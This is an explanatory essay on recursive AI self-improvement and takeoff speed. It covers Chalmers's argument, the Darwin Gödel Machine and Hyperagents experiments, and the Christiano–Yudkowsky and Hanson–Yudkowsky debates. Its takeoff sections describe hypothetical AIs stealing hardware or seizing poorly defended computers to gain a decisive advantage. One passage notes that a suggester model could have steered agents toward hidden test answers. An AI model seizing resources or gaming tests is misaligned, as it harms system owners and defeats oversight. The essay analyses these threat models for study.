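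The number of human brains makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because nobody had a computer to build an AI on until the 1940s, and very few people have tried since. In 1900, one could similarly have said that billions of people had lived and none had built an aeroplane. People have also made machines that surpass them in particular skills, as Samuel did with his checkers program.

People are also badly placed to improve themselves. Somebody who edited an embryo's DNA to make it more intelligent would have to wait perhaps twenty years for the result, and could hardly undo the edit if it went wrong. An AI could change a copy of its code, test it the same afternoon and delete it if it was no better. This difference weakens an objection Yampolskiy mentions, that human-level ability may not be enough for self-improvement because we have access to our own source code, DNA, and still don't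 understand how it produces intelligence.

Chollet's argument works best against a lone machine with roughly the abilities of one person. It is much weaker against the case Hall had in mind, in which a large number of machines can divide up the work and build on each other's results.

### What Hall expected of takeoff

Hall thought his conclusion should reassure people who feared a sudden takeoff. Unlimited improvement would require a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so it would take longer than if one ordinary human-level AI were enough. He also estimated that only the ten or so largest supercomputers of 2007 could run a human-level AI, and that each could run just one. He expected the first versions to be full of bugs, and noted that people take about a decade to become expert in a field.

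Hall's argument also relied on his expectation that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". In 2007, automatic programming, in which a computer writes programs from a description of what they should do, was one of the least developed parts of AI.

This premise no longer holds. By Anthropic's own count, Claude now writes most of the company's code, and language models became useful programmers before any AI reached human level in all areas. Hall's paper gives a good explanation, from his colleague Lou Steinberg, of why automatic programming had been so hard. A program can't work from a short, ordinary description of a task unless it knows a great deal about the world. Nobody managed to write all that knowledge down for a computer, but language models learned much of it from their training text.

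One of the delays Hall counted on is therefore gone. A machine can start doing useful work on its successors while still well below human level at other things. Such a machine may still be below the threshold, because Hall placed that at the level of a research scientist, and choosing which problems to study is still a bottleneck for Claude.

Hall's requirement for a community may also cause less delay than he expected. After training one AI to the level of a research scientist, a company could run as many copies as its computers allowed, without educating each one for a decade. To get the variety he thought a community needs, it might have to train several different models, which would take longer, but still less time than raising a generation of scientists.

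### An introspection threshold

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied von Neumann's idea to language models. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it is capable of "introspection", meaning the ability to simulate its own workings well enough to find and correct its faults, whether or not it is conscious. Below this threshold, errors would accumulate and performance would level off or fall.

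The formal part of their paper uses Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation. For any computable procedure *f* that turns one program into another and always finishes, the theorem guarantees that some program *e* behaves exactly like *f*(*e*). A program can therefore obtain its own source code and work on it. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own source code. Like von Neumann's machine, it uses a stored description of itself twice, once as instructions and once as text to copy.

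The self-improving program in the paper repeats four steps.

1. It reconstructs its source code from a stored description.
2. It simulates itself for a limited number of steps, so that the simulation is sure to end.
3. It evaluates the result.
4. It outputs a modified program, which runs next.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a program must contain a description of this sort if it is finite, can rewrite any part of itself, works out its own edits and gets no copy of its source code from outside. If such a program makes no changes, its output must be its entire source code. To produce that code, it must store a description and expand it, because a finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself and something else as well.

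The condition concerns a program's access to its own code, and a program with no intelligence can meet it. A one-line quine, for example, stores and expands a description of itself. The paper also proves that its self-improving program can eventually turn into any program, but in the proof it runs through all possible texts in order and accepts every change, which is not a practical way to find a better program. According to another theorem, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary successor is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that introspection, as they define it, doesn't guarantee better performance, and that they have no scale for measuring how close a system is to the threshold.

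Self-improvement probably doesn't require that much, either. A laboratory could let a model read its own code and weights from a disk. The theorem wouldn't apply to that model, since it gets its code from outside, but there is no obvious reason why reading a file should stop it from improving. People make better AI models every year without being able to simulate the old ones in their heads or fully explain how they work. They train a new model, test it and keep it if it is better, and a machine could do the same.

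The paper's evidence comes entirely from other researchers' experiments, and the results are mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour, which suggests that it has information about itself that an observer lacks. Song and colleagues tested 21 models on grammar judgements and found no such advantage. When models revise their own answers, the answers tend to stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they often get worse. Zhang and colleagues describe current models as having only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves.

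These experiments show that models' self-knowledge is imperfect and that their self-improvement levels off, but not that the imperfect self-knowledge causes the levelling off. The paper discusses another possible cause, model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety. This could happen even to a system with perfect self-knowledge. A better test would compare systems that differ only in how well they predict their own behaviour, to find out whether the better predictors keep improving for longer.

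The effect of outside feedback suggests that the threshold doesn't depend on the machine alone. Von Neumann insisted that it makes no sense to call a machine good or bad without specifying its surroundings, and his critical size would be smaller for a machine that could pick up ready-made motors instead of bars and muscles. Similarly, a coding agent might keep improving itself with reliable tests and a large library of existing code, but stall without them. People could therefore help a machine past the threshold by making it more capable, or by lowering the threshold with better tools and tests.

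## By what routes could people bring a machine to that level?

People could write a self-improving machine by hand, teach one, evolve one, copy one from a human brain, or train a large model and discover that it has the ability. The routes differ in how much of the work people do, what the machine starts with, and whether the same method could then produce something better.

### Teaching a machine

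Turing's child machine starts with a way of learning and very little knowledge, and people supply the rest by teaching it. Turing didn't expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so he proposed teaching one, seeing how well it learned and then trying another. He compared this process to evolution, with changes to the program in place of mutations and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a fix.

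People could continue this search after they had a child machine as clever as themselves. They might run out of things to teach it before they ran out of ideas for better child machines, since a machine that learns only from human teachers may stop improving soon after it knows what they know. To go further, it would have to learn from its own experiments.

I. J. Good also planned to teach his machine, but he wanted to base its design on a theory of the brain. He built on the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that a concept corresponds to a group of neurons that tend to fire together. With a good theory, people would also know what to change to get a better machine. But engineers have since built very capable neural networks without an agreed theory of how the brain works, so one may not be necessary.

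### Designing a machine to rewrite itself

Yudkowsky's seed AI has to understand its own design, unlike a child machine, which can learn without knowing how it works. The web forum LessWrong describes a seed AI as a program that would begin well below human intelligence and repeatedly rewrite its own source code until it reached human level or higher. People supply a design whose parts the program can understand, so that it can change them deliberately.

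The design has to start above the threshold, because people aren't supposed to help the program afterwards. Lenat's Eurisko was an early attempt at something similar, but it got stuck on its own control code.

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stricter design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

1. People give the machine a goal, a starting program, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its environment.
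2. Part of the machine searches through possible proofs.
3. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would serve the goal better than continuing to search.
4. When it finds one, it makes the rewrite and carries on.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that the rewrite can replace any part of the machine's software, including the proof searcher. The machine compares the rewrite with further searching, which keeps it from accepting a small gain that would rule out a larger one. In principle, a Gödel machine could start with no intelligence beyond the ability to check proofs. Chalmers mentions it in a footnote as a theoretical example of a self-improving system below human level, but he sees large practical obstacles to reaching AI this way.

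The main obstacle is that useful proofs are hard to find. Suppose a programmer is deciding whether to give a coding agent a tool for running tests. The tool might help the agent or confuse it, depending on how the underlying model was trained. Nobody knows a set of axioms from which the answer follows. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, facing this choice, would keep its old code, perhaps forever, even if the tool would have doubled its performance. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible way to build anything like a Gödel machine until agents based on language models arrived, and some of those agents test whether a change helps instead of proving it.

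### Copying nature

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Chalmers argues that people should in principle be able to produce it much faster, since they can plan. In artificial evolution, people supply an environment, a measure of success and computing power, and the machines start as simple programs that vary. The method can produce more capable machines if people run it for longer or improve it.

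One could object that natural evolution needed enormous luck to produce intelligence. Our existence can't show otherwise, because only planets where evolution succeeded have anyone to observe the result.

Brain emulation copies a brain that evolution has already produced instead of repeating the evolutionary process. People scan an adult's brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. The machine then starts with everything that adult knows, including how to do AI research if the adult is an AI researcher.

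### Training a model for something else

To build today's large language models, engineers supply an architecture, a learning algorithm, a large amount of text and a measure of success, such as how well the model predicts the next word. The model starts with random parameters, and training adjusts them. Engineers didn't design these models to improve themselves, but the models learn to program because their training text contains a lot of code. This is close to Turing's plan, except that the model learns mostly from text rather than from a teacher.

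| Route | What people supply | What the machine has at the start | Can the same method go further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child machine | A learning program and an education | Almost no knowledge | Yes, but human teachers may run out of lessons |
| Design from brain theory | A theory, a network and lessons | An untrained network | Yes, if the theory explains why the machine works |
| Seed AI | A design the program can understand | Skill at programming | Yes, if it starts above the threshold |
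| Gödel machine | A goal, axioms and a proof searcher | The ability to check proofs | In principle, but few useful proofs are within reach |
| Artificial evolution | An environment and a measure of success | Simple programs that vary | Yes, with longer runs or a better procedure |
| Brain emulation | A scan and a simulator | An adult's knowledge and skills | It gives faster and more numerous copies, but not clearly cleverer ones |
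| Large trained model | An architecture, a learning algorithm and data | Random parameters | Yes, at a rising cost |

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

The last column of the table matters most to Chalmers's full argument for an intelligence explosion. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as the average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises.

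1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. AI+ will follow within decades.
3. AI++ will follow AI+ within decades.

Each premise assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a war, a ban or a loss of interest.

Chalmers supports the first premise with arguments from brain emulation and evolution. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it, and if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. In 2010, he thought that machine learning or artificial evolution was more likely to succeed than writing the whole program by hand, and that human-level AI within thirty years would be surprising.

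The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produced the first AI, somebody will soon extend it, producing AI+. Without an extendible method, this argument gives no reason to expect AI beyond human level. Ordinary reproduction is his example of a method that isn't obviously extendible. It produces human-level intelligence every day, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce a genius.

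Brain emulation has a similar weakness. Suppose a laboratory copies the brain of a good mathematician without understanding how it works. A better scan makes the copy more faithful, but even a perfect scan would only reproduce the original mathematician. The laboratory could run the copy at ten times normal speed or make a thousand more, but each would be only as intelligent as the original. To make a copy more intelligent, the laboratory would have to alter the simulated brain without knowing which changes would help.

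Now suppose a second laboratory trains a model to the same level, also without understanding how it works. Its staff can train another model with ten times the computing power and more data, and they have good reason to expect a better one. The second laboratory differs from the first in having a training method whose inputs it can increase, and nothing about that method limits the results to human level.

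Each further improvement from this recipe takes more resources, though. A model's prediction error tends to fall as a power of the resources used to train it. If ten times the computing power cuts the error by 10%, the next 10% cut takes another tenfold increase. Lower prediction error also isn't the same as more intelligence. An extendible method can therefore stop being extendible when the money, chips or data run out.

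Chalmers suggests that emulated researchers could look for an extendible method, and might find one much sooner than we would. But AI+ would then come from that method, with brain emulation supplying only the researchers who found it.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh objects that arguments of this kind confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes the objection and gives Walsh's example, a passage in which Chalmers expects that "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm" soon after machine learning produces an AI. But "we" here means people, who can extend the method that made the AI even if the AI can't improve itself. Walsh's objection therefore has more force against the third premise, where the machines have to do the improving. This also means the first AI+ could come entirely from human work, with no self-improving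 machine before it.

### Does a cleverer machine make a proportionally better designer?

The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, if one system is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design. So if each generation builds the best successor it can, every generation gains at least as large a percentage as the one before.

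If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would reach 100 times its starting level after 49 generations, assuming a scale on which such multiples make sense. If the gain starts at 10% but halves with each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, far short of AI++.

Chalmers thinks the thesis has to hold only for as many generations as AI++ requires, and only for some class of machines that people can build. It can also be about an ability other than intelligence, as long as having more of that ability brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to create systems that have it. He suggests programming as a candidate.

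He supports the thesis only briefly, observing that Turing was just somewhat better at design than the average person, yet designed a computer, which the average person doesn't do.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes two objections to this evidence. First, it comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it is a poor guide to what happens after many rounds of improvement. Second, it compares different abilities. Turing had an advantage in designing machines, but his machines couldn't design anything. A chain of improvement requires each machine to have the ability that was used to make it.

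Thorstad also gives five reasons to doubt that rapid growth would last. The most general is that such an ambitious claim needs unusually strong evidence.

- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on it.
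- One slow step can hold up the rest. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth stays the same, the whole process is only ten times as fast.
- Growth eventually meets physical limits. Some transistors are already only about ten times the width of an atom.
- Performance has risen much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other areas, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent.

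The last item depends heavily on the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are designed so that each extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad could reply that anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion should then say which scale they mean and why progress on it would bring proportional progress in designing AI.

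One can accept that ideas get harder to find without giving up on an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this difficulty in a model of AI software research. If A is the level of the technology and R is the amount of research capacity, the model implies:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here δ is a constant, λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose β is 1, so that doubling the technology makes the next 1% gain twice as hard. If the better technology also triples the useful research, growth speeds up by half. If it increases the research by only half, growth slows by a quarter. Growth can therefore speed up despite diminishing returns, but only if research capacity rises faster than the difficulty. In the model, tasks that only people can do may be bottlenecks that limit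 how fast capacity rises.

This does not answer Thorstad's argument from harder ideas, because he meant it to shift the burden of proof rather than to rule out an explosion. Showing that growth might satisfy a condition is not evidence that it will. *Rebooting the Singularity* instead defends a weaker claim about rapid progress, on the grounds that it is better supported and would be nearly as worrying for AI safety. To assess the proportionality thesis itself, we need evidence about whether machines that are better at some task also make better machines, and there is now a little for programming.

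### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own code. Schmidhuber's design can also rewrite itself, but this agent tests each change instead of proving that the change will help.

People supplied a great deal at the start. They wrote the first agent and deliberately kept it simple. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole, and it ran on a language model that stayed fixed throughout. People also chose the tests. SWE-bench is a set of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages.

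The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the one that people wrote. It then repeats five steps.

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
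4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, and then more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

Agents with poor scores keep some chance of becoming parents. An agent that solves half the tasks is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves a fifth of them, if both have the same number of offspring. This lets the search return to an agent whose unusual design didn't help at first. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored worse than their parents.

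After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks it attempted, compared with 20.0% for the human-written agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had acquired tools for viewing and replacing selected parts of a file, and had begun to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran weaker versions of the system for comparison. The Polyglot scores below come from a sample of 50 tasks, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

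| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row bears most directly on recursive self-improvement. In that version, the first agent did all the editing, even as later agents got better at solving tasks. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, where improved agents did the editing. So most of the gain didn't require better editors, but they seem to have added something. They also produced a larger share of new agents that could still edit code, 51.3% compared with 32.5%.

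This comparison tests whether an improved system is better at finding the next improvement, but the two versions didn't have equal budgets. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run of the version with a fixed editor cost about $10,000, so spending may explain some of the difference in scores. Luck is a less likely explanation on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

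The drop from 38.0% on the Polyglot sample to 30.7% on the full benchmark suggests that the sample scores are somewhat inflated. The system tries many agents on the same tasks and keeps the highest score, so the winner has usually been a bit lucky. The model that suggested improvements to the SWE-bench agents could also see the hidden tests for the tasks they had failed. It could have steered the agents towards those answers, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this.

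Better evidence comes from moving the agents to new conditions. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although it had never practised on those tasks. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the first agent's 19.0%. The best Polyglot agent, which had developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, kept little of its advantage when switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 36.8% compared with the first agent's 35.6%. Many of its improvements may have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't have.

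The Darwin Gödel Machine improved only its harness, the code around the model. It didn't change the model, the rules for choosing parents, the step that suggests improvements or the tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say it could in principle rewrite the script that trains its model, but they leave that to future work because training is expensive. With a fixed model, the harness may eventually run out of useful changes, as a program that optimises its own code does, but eighty rounds were too few to show whether it would.

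Every agent in the archive descends from one that people wrote. That first agent could already edit itself because its language model had learned to program, the skill that Eurisko lacked.

### Improving the improver

The fixed step that suggests improvements is especially a problem outside programming, where an agent can get better at a task without getting better at editing itself. People could add a second system to improve the first one's editing, but then they would want a third to improve the second, and so on without end.

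*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this regress by combining the part that solves tasks and the part that makes edits into one program, which can edit all of itself. The system gained about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine, and it improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for training robots. It also gave itself a lasting memory and began tracking how its versions performed.

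These changes helped with more than the original tasks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took agents that had developed on paper reviewing and robotics and set them to produce agents that grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original agents still did this well, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part of them that makes edits. This is more direct evidence of recursive self-improvement than a higher test score, because the ability to improve agents carried over to a new task. But the language models and the tests stayed fixed, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't claim that the improvement speeds itself up.

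Other successors change how the search works. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, so an agent with a mediocre score can still be valuable. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) has agents base their edits on comparisons across several tasks and lines of descent, rather than on a single failure, as earlier systems did. Both systems still edit the code of coding agents.

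Changing the model itself is harder, because a laboratory can test a new file-editing tool in an afternoon but may need weeks and a large budget to train a new model. Some systems go beyond editing a harness and update a model's parameters using data the model generated, but people still design the improvement procedure for most self-improving systems. In July 2026, the journalist Martin Schlak reported in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that AI had improved pieces of the code that determine how fast a model trains, but that no AI could yet make a complete, improved copy of itself.

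Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, told Schlak that he saw about a 10% chance of a self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. He has a stake in the answer, since he co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build one. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, was less confident. He said that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. Schmidhuber's machine would have used proofs to judge results, while the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests that people wrote.

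## Would weaker self-improving machines come before the first powerful one?

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a precursor, meaning a weaker system that does part of the work of improving AI before any system can do most of it. By definition, the first self-improving machine had no self-improving predecessor. But the first powerful one, meaning one that can do most of the work and do it well, could have many precursors, depending on the technology.

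If useful precursors come years earlier, AI research will already have sped up when the powerful machine arrives, and people will have seen how such systems behave. If precursors come only hours earlier, or are too weak to be worth using, the powerful machine will arrive in a world much like today's.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that weaker AI systems would come before powerful ones and would matter. Applied to self-improvement, the argument has four steps.

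1. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI is easier to build than one that is great at it.
2. The mediocre one is already worth having, so people will build it and use it as soon as they can.
3. The mediocre one therefore comes first.
4. By the time the great one arrives, the mediocre one has already sped up progress.

Christiano supports the second step with an argument about investors. If it is worth raising $10 billion for an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising $5 billion six months earlier for one that could only transform it, because the earlier investors would earn enormous profits for those six months.

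Christiano also made a testable forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

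When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky accepted that something slightly worse nearly always comes first. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost could. But the slightly worse version might come only five days earlier, rather than five years.

A slightly less advanced design can also be much less capable. In Yudkowsky's example, a system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs doesn't necessarily have 95% of the final system's ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contained little that was new, but it broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

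The second step fails if a mediocre version isn't useful. Yudkowsky gave the example of Bitcoin, saying he knew of no cryptocurrency that had 95% of its ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions. He added that even a useful AI may change little if something else causes most of the delay. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely helps when approval takes most of the time. The point about delays is a better objection to Christiano's forecast about world output than to his argument about self-improvement, because a laboratory doesn't need a regulator's approval to let a model rewrite its training code, and it gains even if the model saves only a little time.

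### How much would a mediocre self-improver speed things up?

Yudkowsky's main objection is to the fourth step, and it relies on a comparison with nuclear reactors from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile could split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grows when *k*, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away when *k* is below 1.

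For AI, *k* would be the amount of further improvement each unit of improvement produces. Yudkowsky told Christiano that small changes in design can produce large changes in results, because a nuclear pile with a *k* of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a *k* of 1.001.

The difference is real, but a loop with *k* below 1 can still do a lot. Suppose people contribute one unit of improvement, the machines use it to find *k* more units, then use those to find *k*² more, and so on. The total is:

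1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

The machines multiply what people achieve by 2 at a *k* of 0.5, by 10 at 0.9, and by 100 at 0.99. The loop would stop without people, but it would already make research much faster. Fermi's pile behaved in the same way. Each time his team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod further out, the number of neutrons rose and settled at a higher level, until the last pull took *k* past 1.

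Christiano's fourth step therefore depends on how *k* reaches 1. If it rises gradually over several years, the precursors will have sped up research a great deal before it gets there. If a single discovery raises it from 0.5 to 1.5, no precursor will have more than doubled the work people do. Yudkowsky's argument depends on a jump of this kind, but the increase from 0.999 to 1.001 in his figures is too small.

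The number of rounds also matters. Two piles that start at the same level, one with a *k* of 0.999 and the other with a *k* of 1.001, differ by only about 22% after 100 rounds. A reactor can go through 100 rounds in a moment, but they could take years if each round means training a new model.

### Yudkowsky's reasons to expect a jump

One reason they might not is that some parts of an intelligence are of little use until the last one is in place. Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine that a chimpanzee's brain already has perception, a store of concepts, and memory for events and skills, and that adding some capacity for reflection makes it human. A laboratory might similarly assemble most of a general intelligence, see nothing remarkable, and then add the missing part. Yudkowsky compared this to the Wright brothers, who built prototypes but not ones that flew 80% slower.

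Yudkowsky's most important example is human evolution. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of our brains but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. Our brains evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, yet they can also build nuclear power stations. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have made a huge range of abilities possible. The later stages don't seem to have been much harder, either. As he notes in his 2013 paper, getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

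Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival, not usefulness, so we can infer little from their inability to do physics about how hard it would be to make an animal slightly worse at physics than we are. AI companies do select for usefulness, so he expects them to build mediocre self-improving machines before powerful ones.

Yudkowsky considers this an argument from ignorance because it gives a reason why AI might not develop as human intelligence did, but no evidence that it will develop smoothly. According to a comment in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, simple changes that make an ape much better at accumulating culture almost certainly exist, since humans evolved, and the disagreement is over whether AI researchers would overlook the equivalent changes for long.

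With many teams searching, one would probably find a change that makes AI more general while the rest of the system was still crude, so the first general AI would be weaker than a person. Yudkowsky finds this "very plausibly true", but he doesn't think it would give people much extra time, because somebody could then run the crude system on a hundred times as much computing power.

### Overhang

Yudkowsky's reply assumes an overhang, a stock of computing power or easy improvements that a new system could use at once. In his 2013 scenario for an intelligence explosion, the first AI past the threshold rewrites its own software and buys or steals access to far more hardware, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory. By the time these gains run out, it is intelligent enough to design new technology.

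The overhang could be large even at a company that already uses all its chips. Suppose it trains a model on 100,000 chips, and each copy of the finished model needs ten chips to run. The day after training ends, the company can run 10,000 copies on the same chips. But if it has already trained the biggest model it can, it has no spare chips to make the model a hundred times larger.

Precursors would use up some of the easy improvements. *The Low Hanging Fruit of AI Self Improvement* describes AI research as a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each kind of work. On each curve, AI is at first too weak to help, then helps a great deal, and finally runs out of improvements. Weak systems can get through the early curves, but later ones need more intelligence.

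A precursor might fix slow training code years before any machine could invent a better way to train. The first powerful machine would then have no slow code left to fix, but ideas beyond both people and precursors would remain. Precursors therefore make an abrupt rise less likely without ruling it out. How much they matter depends on how many of the improvements they can make.

### Hanson's UberTool

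The economist Robin Hanson disputed the whole picture a decade before Christiano. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could "foom", their word for improving itself extremely fast. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improved tools to itself and keep using them to make better ones. When its costs are low enough, it will suddenly enter most industries and dominate them. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

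Hanson said that tools do improve one another, but these bursts of improvement usually end quickly. No more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky answered that UberTool's idea would have to look clearly bigger than farming. He would also distrust the company if it talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan wouldn't.

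Hanson thought the nearest thing to a real UberTool was the team led by computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and his team used its own tools to build better ones. In 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, decades before most people had seen any of them. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools never seemed to make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools.

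Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software. A tool needs a few key insights and thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. A small team can't easily produce them all, however good its main idea.

Yudkowsky attributed the difference partly to "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse helps an engineer edit a document but doesn't make the engineer cleverer, so in terms of the reactor, Engelbart's *k* was well below 1. An AI that improves its own reasoning could use the better reasoning at once.

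Hanson didn't see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. We can't settle this from Engelbart's example, since people did all the thinking in his loop. Hanson's point about small insights is harder to dismiss because it also applies to machines. An AI that thinks of a better training method still has to find out which of its many details make it work, and experiments take computing time.

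### One project or many?

Hanson also expected the gains to be spread over many firms. He wrote that the best competitor's lead over the others tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning one round makes it easier to win the next. The lead tends to be small when firms can copy each other, follow the same standards or need each other's products.

Hanson compared several great changes in history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form that arose on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. His main explanation was that information had come to leak much more easily, partly because people shared more standards. A farmer could learn by watching a neighbour plant crops, but early organisms couldn't study a rival's chemistry.

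Leaks are common in AI too, because researchers change employers, publish papers and test each other's products. Yudkowsky agreed that all of Hanson's factors mattered but added others with the opposite effect. Competitors with very different designs learn less from each other, and those who think they are racing for a single prize have less reason to share. Two firms can use the same idea at once but not the full capacity of the same chips, so an AI might also gain an advantage by seizing poorly defended computers and then defending them against its rivals.

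In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky outlined the view he attributed to Hanson, though Hanson hadn't confirmed it. In this view, any single AI would matter little compared with an economy of seven billion people, so most of its progress would come from outside research. As AI got cheaper and did more of the work, growth would rise gradually until the world economy was doubling every one to twelve months. Both men expected enormous change but disagreed about whether it would start in one place.

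Even a gradual takeoff could leave one project in charge. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* considers how long a lead a group needs for a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to take over the world if it chooses to. During and after the industrial revolution, a thirty-year lead in technology may have been enough. If progress became ten times as fast, the same lead would take three years, and at a hundred times as fast it would take about four months. On this reasoning, even if Hanson is right that information leaks, one project could still gain a decisive advantage at that speed if the leaks take longer than four months.

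### Capable first, self-improving later

Hanson and Yudkowsky both assumed that self-improvement, by an AI or by an economy full of AIs, would carry AI far beyond people. But in 2022 Soares and Bensinger, two of Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* that people might "fumble their way" to an extremely capable AI before it did much self-improvement.

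They explain the change by the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. In 2003, no approach to AI worked well, including deep learning. It was reasonable to guess that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, and that they would then write a small, tidy seed AI. Instead, engineers found methods that produce capable systems without anyone understanding how the systems think. A machine with such a messy mind might learn to design dangerous new technology before it understood its own workings.

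Soares and Bensinger still think self-improvement could be important early on. They say MIRI had discussed it mainly to show that AI could far surpass people, not to predict how the first such AI would arise. One reader objected that MIRI, under its earlier name, had planned to build a seed AI.

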